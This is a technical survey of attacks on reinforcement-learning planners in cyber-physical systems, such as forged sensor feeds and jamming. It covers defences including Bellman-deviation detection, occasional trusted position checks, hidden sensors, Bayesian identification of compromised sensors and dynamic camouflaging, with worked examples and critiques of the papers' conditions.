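A replay attack requires no knowledge of the system, while a perfect simulation requires complete knowledge. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied an attacker between these extremes. The attacker at first only watches the commands and states to estimate how the system behaves, then takes over both links.

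In the simplest case, the state is a single number that follows X′ = aX + U + W, where U is the command and W is random noise. The attacker knows everything except a. Suppose a is 1.1 and the attacker estimates it as 1.0. The forged states V then follow V′ = 1.0V + U + noise. A defender who knows a can calculate V′ − 1.1V − U. With real feedback, the result would be only noise, but with forged feedback it is noise − 0.1V. When V is 5, the result is off by 0.5 on average.

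*Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) calculates how long such an attacker can hide from a defender who knows the system exactly. The evidence the defender gains at each step grows with the square of the attacker's estimation error, so even a small error eventually exposes the attack. For a given level of confidence, how long the attacker can stay hidden is proportional to how long it spent learning.

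Rani and Franceschetti consider a planner that has no model of the system. The system is an MDP with finitely many states, and the planner has a Q-table whose entries are all within some error ε of their true values. The attacker forges states using its own estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities P. The rewards the planner receives match the forged states, as they would if the planner calculated rewards from its sensor readings.

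To estimate P, the attacker counts how often each state followed each state-action pair. Rani and Franceschetti prove that, among unbiased estimates, these frequencies leave the least evidence for their detector on average. For a pair it has never seen, the attacker assumes every next state is equally likely.

### Bellman deviation detection

The detector uses the same prediction error that drives Q-learning, with the sign reversed. After each step it calculates

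d = Q(s, a) − r − γ V(s′)

where V(s′) is the highest entry for the reported next state. The Bellman equation, after which the method is named, says that with a perfect table the average of d is zero for every pair. The detector averages d separately for each pair (s, a), leaves out pairs with too few visits, and raises the alarm if the largest average, ignoring its sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε.

For example, let γ = 0.4 and suppose an action always earns a reward of 3. It leads to a state worth 6 half the time and a state worth 4 the other half, so its correct entry is 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. The prediction errors are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero. If the attacker's simulation leads to the better state 90% of the time, the average becomes 5 − (3 + 0.4 × 5.8) = −0.32, which the planner can detect without knowing either probability.

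A real table is imperfect, so the averages differ from zero even without an attack. The entry Q(s, a) can be wrong by up to ε, and errors in the values of the next states can add another γε after discounting. The alarm threshold is therefore set at ε + γε = (1 + γ)ε, the farthest from zero that the average can settle without an attack.

### The information-advantage condition

Under attack, the average gains an extra term, the value drift:

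drift(s, a) = Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ] × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ]

The sum is over all next states, and V* is the true value under the best policy. The drift is the error that the attacker's model makes in the expected reward plus the discounted future value. In the example above, it is −0.32.

The planner's own error can partly cancel the drift. In the worst case, it subtracts (1 + γ)ε from the drift's size, and what remains still has to exceed the threshold:

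|drift| − (1 + γ)ε > (1 + γ)ε

This gives |drift| > 2(1 + γ)ε. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest drift over all pairs the minimum value drift, and the requirement that it satisfy this inequality the information-advantage condition. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.7 and the drift must exceed 1.4. To be sure of detecting the drift of 0.32, the planner would need a table accurate to within 0.32/2.8, or about 0.11.

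A defender with an exact model can detect any error by watching for long enough. The planner's table offers no such guarantee, because more observations average out the noise but don't correct the table.

An attacker can also weaken the evidence by interfering only part of the time. If the attack is active for a fraction ν of the time, the average contains ν times the drift, so the condition becomes ν × |drift| > 2(1 + γ)ε. In the example, an attack active half the time meets this condition only if |drift| exceeds 2.8. The condition assumes that the attacker is active equally often for every pair. It also ignores the moment when the attacker restores the real feed and the robot may appear to jump from its simulated position to its true one.

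Rani and Franceschetti prove that a late start to the attack doesn't change the final averages, but it can greatly delay the alarm. Suppose a pair's average is zero in normal operation and moves towards 1.5 once an attack begins. If the planner has already visited the pair 10,000 times, the average reaches the threshold of 0.7 only after another 8,750 visits. A running total like CUSUM drops back to zero in normal operation, so those 10,000 visits would not delay its alarm.

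Measuring ε would require the true Q-function, so the planner has to use an overestimate. Rani and Franceschetti suggest computing one with bootstrap methods, which resample the planner's data. If the estimate is twice the true error, the drift has to be 50% larger to guarantee detection than it would with an exact estimate.

### A race to learn

Whether the planner has the advantage depends on how much data each side has. The attacker's frequencies have errors that shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much watching halves the drift. The planner then has to halve its own error. With a suitable learning method, its error also shrinks with the square root of the data, so halving it takes four times as much training. The required training time therefore grows in proportion to the attacker's learning time. Rani and Franceschetti give it as proportional to

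t_b (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

where t_b is the number of steps the attacker watched. The factor multiplying t_b is about 9 at γ = 0.4, 3,600 at γ = 0.9 and 4 billion at γ = 0.999, the value Bozkurt and colleagues used on their grid. The formula leaves out a constant, so these are not actual ratios of training times, but they show how quickly a long horizon increases the planner's burden. The true increase may be smaller. As γ approaches 1, the values of different states can spread further apart, which makes the same modelling error easier to detect, and the proof treats that spread as constant.

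The power in the formula is also too low for ordinary Q-learning. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that its data requirement can grow with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Other methods need only the third power, including a version of Q-learning that reduces the noise in its updates. In both cases the growth is still proportional to t_b, because the error still shrinks with the square root of the data.

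A poor choice of learning rate can greatly increase the training a planner needs to keep up with its attacker. Rani and Franceschetti's test planner uses a rate of 1/n at the nth update of an entry. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) shows that with this rate, the error in the starting table can shrink as slowly as n^−(1−γ). At γ = 0.4 this is n^−0.6, which is faster than n^−0.5. At γ = 0.9 it is n^−0.1, so a planner whose attacker collects ten times as much data could need 100,000 times as much training to keep up. A rate of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) avoids this problem.

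Uneven visits can slow learning further. For γ above 0.5, *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvári, 1997) proves a convergence rate whose exponent is (1 − γ) times the ratio of visits to the least-visited state-action pair to visits to the most-visited one. A planner that mostly repeats a few actions makes this ratio small, which slows the proven rate.

The race also depends on when the attacker starts watching. An attacker present from the start of training has as much data as the planner, and counting transitions uses that data at least as efficiently as Q-learning. The planner has the best chance of getting ahead if it trains before the attacker gains access.

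### The random-walk test

Rani and Franceschetti tested the detector on a robot moving along a line of 11 cells, numbered from −5 to 5. At each step, the planner tells the robot to move left, move right or stay. The robot ends up in the intended cell with probability 0.6, one cell to the left or right of it with probability 0.15 each, and two cells to the left or right with probability 0.05 each. The reward is 5 in the centre cell and falls by 1 with each cell of distance from it. The discount factor is 0.4.

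In the first test, the planner trained on 5,000 steps and the attacker watched 1,000. The largest average deviation stayed below the threshold in normal operation and settled above it under attack.

They then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. Detection was likely when the planner had trained for much longer than the attacker, and unlikely when the attacker had trained for longer. On a heat map of the results, the boundary between these two regions is roughly a straight line, as the theory predicts.

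The heat map covers only trials with an attack. A planner that underestimated its own error would set the threshold too low and detect almost every attack, but also raise many false alarms. Rani and Franceschetti report no false-alarm rate for these trials and don't explain how they set the error bound. The test also uses a reward that depends only on the current cell, so it doesn't cover one of the paper's main extensions, to rewards that also depend on the next state.

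A discount factor of 0.4 makes learning easy for the planner but limits the drift. Cell values calculated directly from the printed move probabilities range from about 1.1 at the ends to 8.0 in the centre. The largest possible drift is then about 2.7, so a planner with an error of 0.5 could never meet the condition against an attack that is active half the time.

The attacker's gaps in knowledge can still be large enough to detect. For example, an attacker that never saw the planner order a move right from the centre might simulate a jump to a random cell. The drift for this pair would be about 0.9, which the planner is sure to detect if its error is below 0.33 and it gives that order often enough. But the attacker learns by watching the planner, so it tends to know least about the orders the planner seldom gives.

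### Is the condition necessary?

Rani and Franceschetti state that their detector can guarantee detection without false alarms if and only if the minimum drift exceeds 2(1 + γ)ε. This condition is sufficient, at least in the limit of endless observation, but not necessary. It uses the smallest drift over all pairs, while the alarm responds to the largest average, so one badly simulated pair is enough to set off the alarm even if the attacker has simulated every other pair perfectly.

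The line of 11 cells has 33 pairs of cell and order. If the attacker's errors for these pairs were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the largest would typically be nearly 90 times the smallest. To satisfy the stated condition, the planner would need a table nearly 90 times as accurate as one that could catch the largest error, and building it would take about 8,000 times as much data. The gap between the largest and smallest errors widens as the system grows, because having more pairs tends to make the smallest error smaller and the largest larger.

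The test may contain a counterexample, because Rani and Franceschetti call the two end cells absorbing, which normally means that the robot can never leave them. An attacker who saw the robot reach an end cell and stay there would simulate that cell perfectly. The minimum drift would then be zero, and the condition could not hold however well the planner had trained. But the printed probabilities let the robot step back from the ends, so "absorbing" may only mean that it can't go past them.

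An earlier version of the method, in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2023), bounded the largest average under attack, which is the quantity the alarm uses. But its threshold required an estimate of the attacker's modelling error, which a planner would rarely have. The 2026 threshold is much more practical because it depends only on the planner's own error.

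Replacing the smallest drift with the largest among the pairs visited often enough gives a better condition, but it is still sufficient, not necessary, because the planner's own error can add to the drift instead of cancelling it. With a threshold of 0.7, an average of 0.6 in normal operation and a drift of 0.2 in the same direction would add up to 0.8 and trigger the alarm, although 0.2 is far below 1.4, twice the threshold.

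A planner could also do better with a different test. If it recorded each pair's average deviation during a period without attacks, it could later look for changes from that baseline. The difference between the two averages is

Σ [ P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) ] × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where V now comes from the planner's own table. The error in Q(s, a) has dropped out, so the planner no longer needs a margin of (1 + γ)ε and could detect much smaller drifts. The baseline has its own sampling error, so the planner would still need clean data in proportion to the attacker's, but not the additional training that a long horizon requires.

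Rani and Franceschetti also claim that no detection algorithm can make the required training time grow more slowly than the attacker's learning time. Their proof applies the information-advantage condition to every algorithm, although the condition describes at most their own. The conclusion may still be right, because telling apart two distributions whose probabilities differ by about 1/√t_b generally takes a number of samples proportional to t_b. A planner without prior knowledge has to collect those samples itself.

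### What the Q-function cannot reveal

All of these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they hold as the number of visits to each pair goes to infinity. They don't establish how many visits are enough or how many false alarms to expect before then. The theory allows reward noise with infinite variance. The averages still converge under such noise, but they can converge very slowly, and a single extreme reward could set off an alarm.

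The detector also misses errors that leave the expected value unchanged. On the line of 11 cells, two cells at the same distance from the centre have the same reward and value. Suppose the attacker simulates the robot correctly but reverses the sign of every new position. A planner at cell 4 that orders a move left would most often see the robot arrive at −3, seven cells away. The drift is zero for every pair, so the averages would stay within the normal bound and the alarm would not go off.

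A monitor that counted transitions would detect this almost immediately, using at most 363 counters (11 for each of the 33 pairs). The attacker already keeps the same kind of record. A planner can choose its actions without a model while its monitor learns one, and this is often practical in systems small enough for a Q-table. Value-based detection would be more useful in systems too large for such counts, but Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural networks to future work. Rani's *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection of Man-In-The-Middle-Attacks* derives a similar condition for linear systems with random disturbances.

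If the attacker's model is exact, the drift is zero for every pair, and counting transitions doesn't reveal the forgery either. This is a perfect illusory attack, which no statistical test can expose, however long the planner trains or observes.

Detection then requires something the attacker doesn't know. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains why, using the example of a dishonest sensor that knows every command. The sensor can replace the system's real noise with invented noise from the same distribution, and nobody can prove the noise is fake. If the controller secretly adds a small random signal to its commands, honest readings will contain traces of that signal, which the sensor can't reproduce without knowing the signal. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) also relies on hiding the added signal from the attacker. But the attacker in Rani and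 Franceschetti's setting reads every command, including any random signal in it, and can include the signal's effects in the simulation. Random commands can still make the attacker's learning harder, as Khojasteh and colleagues show, but this helps only until the attacker's model becomes exact.

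## How can a planner defend itself when it cannot trust its sensors?

In the secure-planning game, the planner always sees the robot's true position, but an attacker who alters observations hides it. Suppose two cells look the same, and the robot has to turn left in one and right in the other to avoid a trap. A planner that sees the true cell always succeeds, but one that can't tell the cells apart has to guess. A table with one row per true state doesn't help, because the planner doesn't know which row to use.

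When information is hidden, the planner may also have to remember everything it has observed, since how the robot arrived can indicate which cell it is in. It may also have to randomise, which gained it nothing when both players saw everything. Suppose the attacker can steer the robot into either cell. If it knows that the planner always turns left, the robot always ends up in the trap, but if the planner tosses a coin, the robot escapes half the time.

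Adversarial training and smoothing make a planner less sensitive to false observations, and Bellman deviation detection can sometimes expose them. However, none of these methods determines the robot's location.

### The best attack and the best defence

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, work out how hard the problem is for each side. They divide every time step into four moments at which the attacker can interfere:

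1. The world enters a state, and the attacker can change the state itself, for example by moving the robot.
2. The planner is about to receive an observation, and the attacker can replace it.
3. The planner chooses an action, and the attacker can replace that too.
4. The planner is about to receive a reward, and the attacker can change the amount.

For a fixed planner, the attacker's problem is again an MDP, which McMahan and colleagues call a meta-MDP. Its state records what has happened so far in the current step, and its actions are the changes the attacker may make at that point. The meta-MDP generalises an earlier MDP for attacks on observations and covers any combination of the four kinds of change. The attacker receives its own reward only on every fourth move, so each move has a discount factor of γ^(1/4), which is about 0.974 when γ = 0.9.

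The meta-MDP is not much larger than the original problem. If the attacker leaves the rewards alone, a robot on 100 cells with five possible actions needs a meta-MDP with on the order of 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000 states. The attacker can therefore compute the best attack in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. An attacker without a model can learn the attack by interfering with the planner and observing the results.

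An attack counts as "stealthy" here if it keeps to the attacker's fixed list of permitted changes for each situation. This definition is weak because it excludes evidence that builds up over many steps, so a monitor like CUSUM might still detect such an attack.

For the defence, McMahan and colleagues assume that the planner commits to a policy first and the attacker then responds as well as it can. If the attacker cannot alter observations and the planner sees the true state, this is a turn-based game with full information. A task with a fixed number of steps can then be solved backwards from the last step. Against an attacker who only replaces actions and wants the planner to do badly, the value of state s at step h is

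V_h(s) = max over a of min over ā of [ r_h(s, ā) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, ā) V_(h+1)(s′) ]

where a is the chosen action, ā the action that takes effect, and the sum is over the next states s′. For 100 cells, five actions and 20 steps, that takes at most 100 × 5 × 5 × 20 = 50,000 comparisons. Endless tasks can also be solved in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, but the work increases as γ approaches 1, where Bozkurt and colleagues' learning method needs it to be.

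Once the attacker can alter observations, finding the best defence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem remains NP-hard even if the planner accepts a nearly optimal policy or considers only policies that use the current observation. The proof uses an attacker that has only one false observation available in each state, so the attack is a fixed way of hiding the state. The planner then faces an ordinary partially observable problem, which was already known to be NP-hard. The missing information therefore makes the problem hard even when the attacker has no choices to make.

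McMahan and colleagues tested attacks and defences on a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava. The robot has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each further step there, and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible score is 3. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored areas, at the top right and bottom left. It cut the score to −100 by altering the robot's observations, to −160 by altering its actions, and only to 0 by moving it directly.

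The defended planner still scored 3, because it took the robot between the two unmonitored areas. Avoiding them didn't lengthen the route, since every route that goes only right and down takes 18 moves. The test shows how useful it is to know where attacks can happen. But the defended robot never received a false observation, so the test doesn't show that a planner can act well when it receives one. McMahan and colleagues warn that even an optimal defence may be useless against too powerful an attacker, and that the planner then has to detect more.

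### Checking the position from time to time

One remedy is an occasional observation that the attacker can't alter. Elfar and colleagues apply this to a drone that navigates by GPS while an attacker spoofs the signal. A human operator can check the drone's position by comparing its camera feed with a map. Each check takes the operator's time and can fail, so the planner has to decide when to ask for one.

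The attacker stays hidden by keeping each error small. When the planner orders the drone north, the attacker can make it go north, north-east or north-west, but Elfar and colleagues assume that other detectors would catch any larger deviation. The planner doesn't know which way the drone went, and the uncertainty grows with every move. After three moves north, the drone could be in any of seven cells.

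Standard software for solving stochastic games can't handle this directly, because it lets a player's strategy depend on the whole state, including the parts that should be hidden. Elfar and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the sequence of moves, in what they call a delayed-action game. The planner first makes all its moves up to the next check. The attacker then makes its moves for the same steps, each limited by the planner's order for that step, and chance determines whether the check succeeds. The planner's strategy can't depend on the attacker's moves because, in the model, they haven't happened yet. They prove that this game has the same outcomes as the original, with the same probabilities.

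The reordering favours the attacker, who effectively knows every order up to the next check before making its first move. If a check fails in the model, the attacker also replays all its moves since the last successful check and may choose different ones. A strategy that works in this game should therefore also work against a real attacker, but it may be too cautious, and in some systems the planner may find no strategy at all.

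A successful check reveals the true position, and the game restarts from there. This splits the problem into smaller games that a computer can solve separately, which matters because each game grows exponentially with the number of steps between checks. On an eight-by-eight map, a game with four steps had 11,608 states and one with seven had 876,550, and the time to build the model rose from 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes.

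In the test, the drone had to reach a target without entering hazard zones. Elfar and colleagues used features such as landmarks to assign each check a probability of success, which depended on both the drone's believed position and its true one. The best time for the first check was step 4 if the attacker could interfere after the drone's second step, and step 3 if it could interfere after the first. Checking later probably helps at first because a larger position error is easier to see on camera, but a drone that flies too long without a check may enter a hazard zone.

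The drone needed at least three checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching the target. With three, its probability of success was between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on the attacker. The planner is guaranteed only the lower figure, so even with a trusted camera, the worst attacker stops the drone about two times in three.

### Choosing which sensors to query

A planner with several sensors can instead try to plan around an attacker who can't block all of them. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which the planner chooses an action and a set of sensors to query at each step. The attacker sees the true state and the query, then jams some sensors. Each remaining sensor reports only whether the robot is inside that sensor's coverage area.

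The planner keeps a list of all the states the robot could be in. After each action, it works out where the robot could have gone from each state on the list, then crosses out the states that contradict the readings. The planner knows which sensors the attacker has jammed, as is usually the case with radio jamming. Jamming removes information without falsifying it, so the true state always stays on the list.

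The method depends on that last property, which fails for the false observations in the original problem. A single forged reading could make the planner cross the true state off its list, and every later decision would then rely on the wrong list. The method therefore covers a weaker attacker than the one McMahan and colleagues consider, and one who does not try to hide.

The planner needs a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1 whatever the attacker jams. To find one, the designer needs to know which moves are possible but not how likely they are. The search is difficult because the number of possible lists of states doubles with every extra state. The eight states in the paper's example give at most 255 lists, while the 63 cells of the seven-by-nine grid would give about nine quintillion.

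In the example, the planner could guarantee success from five starting states when nobody attacked. If the attacker could jam either of two particular sensors, the planner could still guarantee success from all five, but it had to give up one of its queries. If the attacker could jam any one sensor, the planner could guarantee success from only four. An earlier paper, *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (2021), analysed what an attacker gains when the planner mistakes jamming for random sensor failures. The difference matters because a random failure eventually clears up if the planner keeps querying the sensor, but an attacker can jam the same sensor every time.

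### A sensor the attacker doesn't know about

*Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) adds a hidden sensor to this game. The attacker doesn't know the sensor exists until the planner queries it, and then needs some time before it can jam the sensor. This makes the game a hypergame, in which the players have different beliefs about the game itself. The attacker plans for a game without the hidden sensor, while the planner knows both the real game and the one the attacker thinks it is playing.

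In their smallest example, the robot's first move takes it to one of two cells. In one cell, action a leads to the goal and action b to a trap, and in the other the outcomes are reversed. Only sensor B can tell the cells apart. If the attacker knows about B, it jams the sensor and the planner has to guess. If B is hidden from the attacker, the planner queries it right after the first move, learns which cell the robot is in, and gets the robot to the goal.

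The planner has to choose carefully when to reveal the sensor, because it can surprise the attacker only once. Udupa and colleagues work backwards to find the right moment. They first find all the situations from which the planner can win after revealing the sensor, given the attacker's delay. They then look for a strategy that reaches one of these situations while the attacker still believes it is playing the simpler game.

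They also prove that the planner gains nothing by making moves the attacker would consider irrational before it uses the sensor. If the planner can already guarantee success, it doesn't need the sensor. If the attacker can guarantee that the planner fails, even perfect sensing wouldn't help. If neither can guarantee the outcome, any such move leads to a position that is lost with or without the sensor.

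Two tests measured how many starting positions let the planner guarantee success. The delay is the number of steps during which the attacker can't jam the newly revealed sensor.

| Delay | Network with 25 nodes | Six-by-six grid |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden sensor | 9 | 6 |
| 0 steps | 9 | 6 |
| 1 step | 12 | 8 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 12 |
| 3 steps | 15 | 14 |

Udupa and colleagues found no benefit from hiding the sensor when there is no delay. A longer delay helps because some routes need the sensor more than once. From one cell of the grid, the robot has to use the sensor to find out where each of its next two moves took it. With a delay of one step, the attacker jams the second reading.

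The planner has to know the delay in advance. If it overestimates the delay, it may reveal the sensor too early and lose its guarantee. Computing the strategy was also slow for such a small problem, taking 7 to 20 minutes for the 36-cell grid.

More recent papers study similar contests from the attacker's side. In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025), one player chooses its sensors as it goes, and the other exploits what those sensors miss. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies an attacker who alters sensors, within a limited budget, to lead a robot to a decoy goal.

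### Finding the compromised sensor

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) presents a defence against forged readings, not just missing ones. The attacker can falsify readings from any of the sensors, including several at once, but can't alter the commands or the planner's software. The planner tracks the probability that each sensor is compromised and stops using the ones it no longer trusts.

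The first source of evidence is an ordinary anomaly detector, which raises separate alarms for quantities such as position and speed. Each quantity depends on a known set of sensors, so if the alarms concern only quantities that depend on the camera, the camera is the sensor most likely to be under attack.

The second source is a comparison between two estimates of the state, one made with all the sensors and one without the suspect sensor. The planner checks which estimate better predicts the next measurement. Suppose it gives the camera a 50% chance of being compromised, and the measurement is ten times as likely according to the estimate without the camera. The probability that the camera is compromised then rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

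The planner can speed this up by choosing a command for which the two estimates predict very different results. Andersson and Dán measure the difference with KL divergence and accept only commands that are safe under both estimates. This works only if the effect of a command depends on the state. For example, pushing a cart with a pendulum moves the pendulum differently at different angles, so two estimates that disagree about the angle predict different motions. If a command has the same effect in every state, both predictions shift by the same amount and the planner learns nothing extra.

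Such test commands can push the machine off course, so the planner uses them only when the probability that a sensor is compromised is neither very low nor very high. In tests on an inverted pendulum, the method clearly outperformed existing defences that reduce the influence of outlying measurements and others that rely on predictions, especially in long attacks.

The method needs a good model of the system and at least some uncompromised sensors. If the attacker controls every sensor, as in a man-in-the-middle attack, the planner has no uncorrupted estimate to compare against.

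### Hiding the dynamics during learning

To forge all the sensor readings convincingly, an attacker needs an accurate model of the system. Mukherjee and Adetola (2021), in *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, try to keep the attacker from learning one. Neither side knows the system at first. The planner learns to control it by trying varied commands, while the attacker records those commands and the resulting states. The attacker uses this data to build a model for a covert attack, in which it sends false commands and subtracts their predicted effects from the readings.

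The system is linear, with a state x that changes at the rate

ẋ = Ax + B(u + ψ)

where u is the command and A and B are unknown. The defence is the extra signal ψ, which depends on the state and on time. The designer adds it at a point inside the machine that the attacker can neither observe nor alter. The attacker sees only u and x, so it mistakes the effect of ψ for part of the system's own behaviour. The planner knows ψ and can correct for it, and the designer removes the signal when learning ends.

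Suppose the true system is ẋ = −x + u and the hidden signal during learning is 0.5x. The attacker concludes that the system follows ẋ = −0.5x + u. Later the attacker adds a constant 1 to a command of zero. The true state settles at 1, but the attacker's model predicts 2, so the attacker subtracts 2 from the readings. The operator sees −1 instead of 0, which exposes the attack.

Unlike a random signal added to the commands, ψ enters the system after the point where the attacker is listening.

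The disguise requires the planner to collect more data. With n numbers in the state and m in the command, the planner needs at least n(n + 1)/2 + 2nm independent measurements instead of n(n + 1)/2 + nm. In the first test, a network of six agents with one state and one command each, this raises the minimum from 57 to 93.

In that test, the planner learned the same controller, to four decimal places, as without the disguise. An attack that had been invisible in the readings now disturbed them noticeably. The second test used a model of a power grid with four generators. Most of the controller's settings were accurate, but a few were off by 2% to 3%. The attack again became visible.

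These results are weaker than they look, because Mukherjee and Adetola assumed how wrong the attacker's model would be instead of having the attacker learn one from the data. In the first test, they based this assumption on the hidden signal's initial strength, 0.306, which they doubled to 0.612. But the signal's strength never exceeded 0.43 and averaged about 0.35 over the two seconds of learning. Over a full cycle of about six seconds, it averages almost zero, so an attacker who listened for longer might learn a nearly correct model.

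The simulated systems also had no random noise, which makes any disturbance easy to see. The attacker can alter commands once the machine is in use, so it could send small test commands and learn the true dynamics after the designer has removed the disguise.

### What each defence needs

| Defence | What the planner must trust | Model it needs | What must stay secret | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
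| Occasional position checks | Camera link and operator | Movements, and how often checks succeed | Nothing | Small false GPS errors |
| Choosing sensors to query | Any reading that arrives | Which moves are possible | Nothing | Jamming |
| Hidden sensor | Any reading that arrives | Which moves are possible, and the attacker's delay | The sensor, until its first use | Jamming |
| Finding the compromised sensor | Command link and some of the sensors | Full dynamics and noise | Nothing | False readings from some sensors |
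| Disguised dynamics | A point inside the machine | None, but the system must be linear | The added signal | Eavesdropping, then forged readings |

Each of these defences relies on something the attacker doesn't know or can't tamper with. Defences based on secrecy are the least durable, because the planner reveals a hidden sensor by using it, and an attacker can later learn disguised dynamics. A trusted camera remains useful even if the attacker knows about it, though someone has to protect its link and pay for the operator's time.

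Only the disguise works without a model, and it doesn't help the planner choose safe actions during an attack. Occasional checks may be easier to combine with model-free learning. In a delayed-action game, the planner needs to know only the last confirmed position and the orders it has given since, and minimax-Q could in principle use these as its state. On the seven-by-nine grid, with four possible orders and exactly four steps since the last confirmed position, the planner would have 63 × 4⁴ = 16,128 states, before adding the task's automaton and the attacker's moves. With seven steps it would have about a million, so it would have to check its position often to keep the table small enough to learn.
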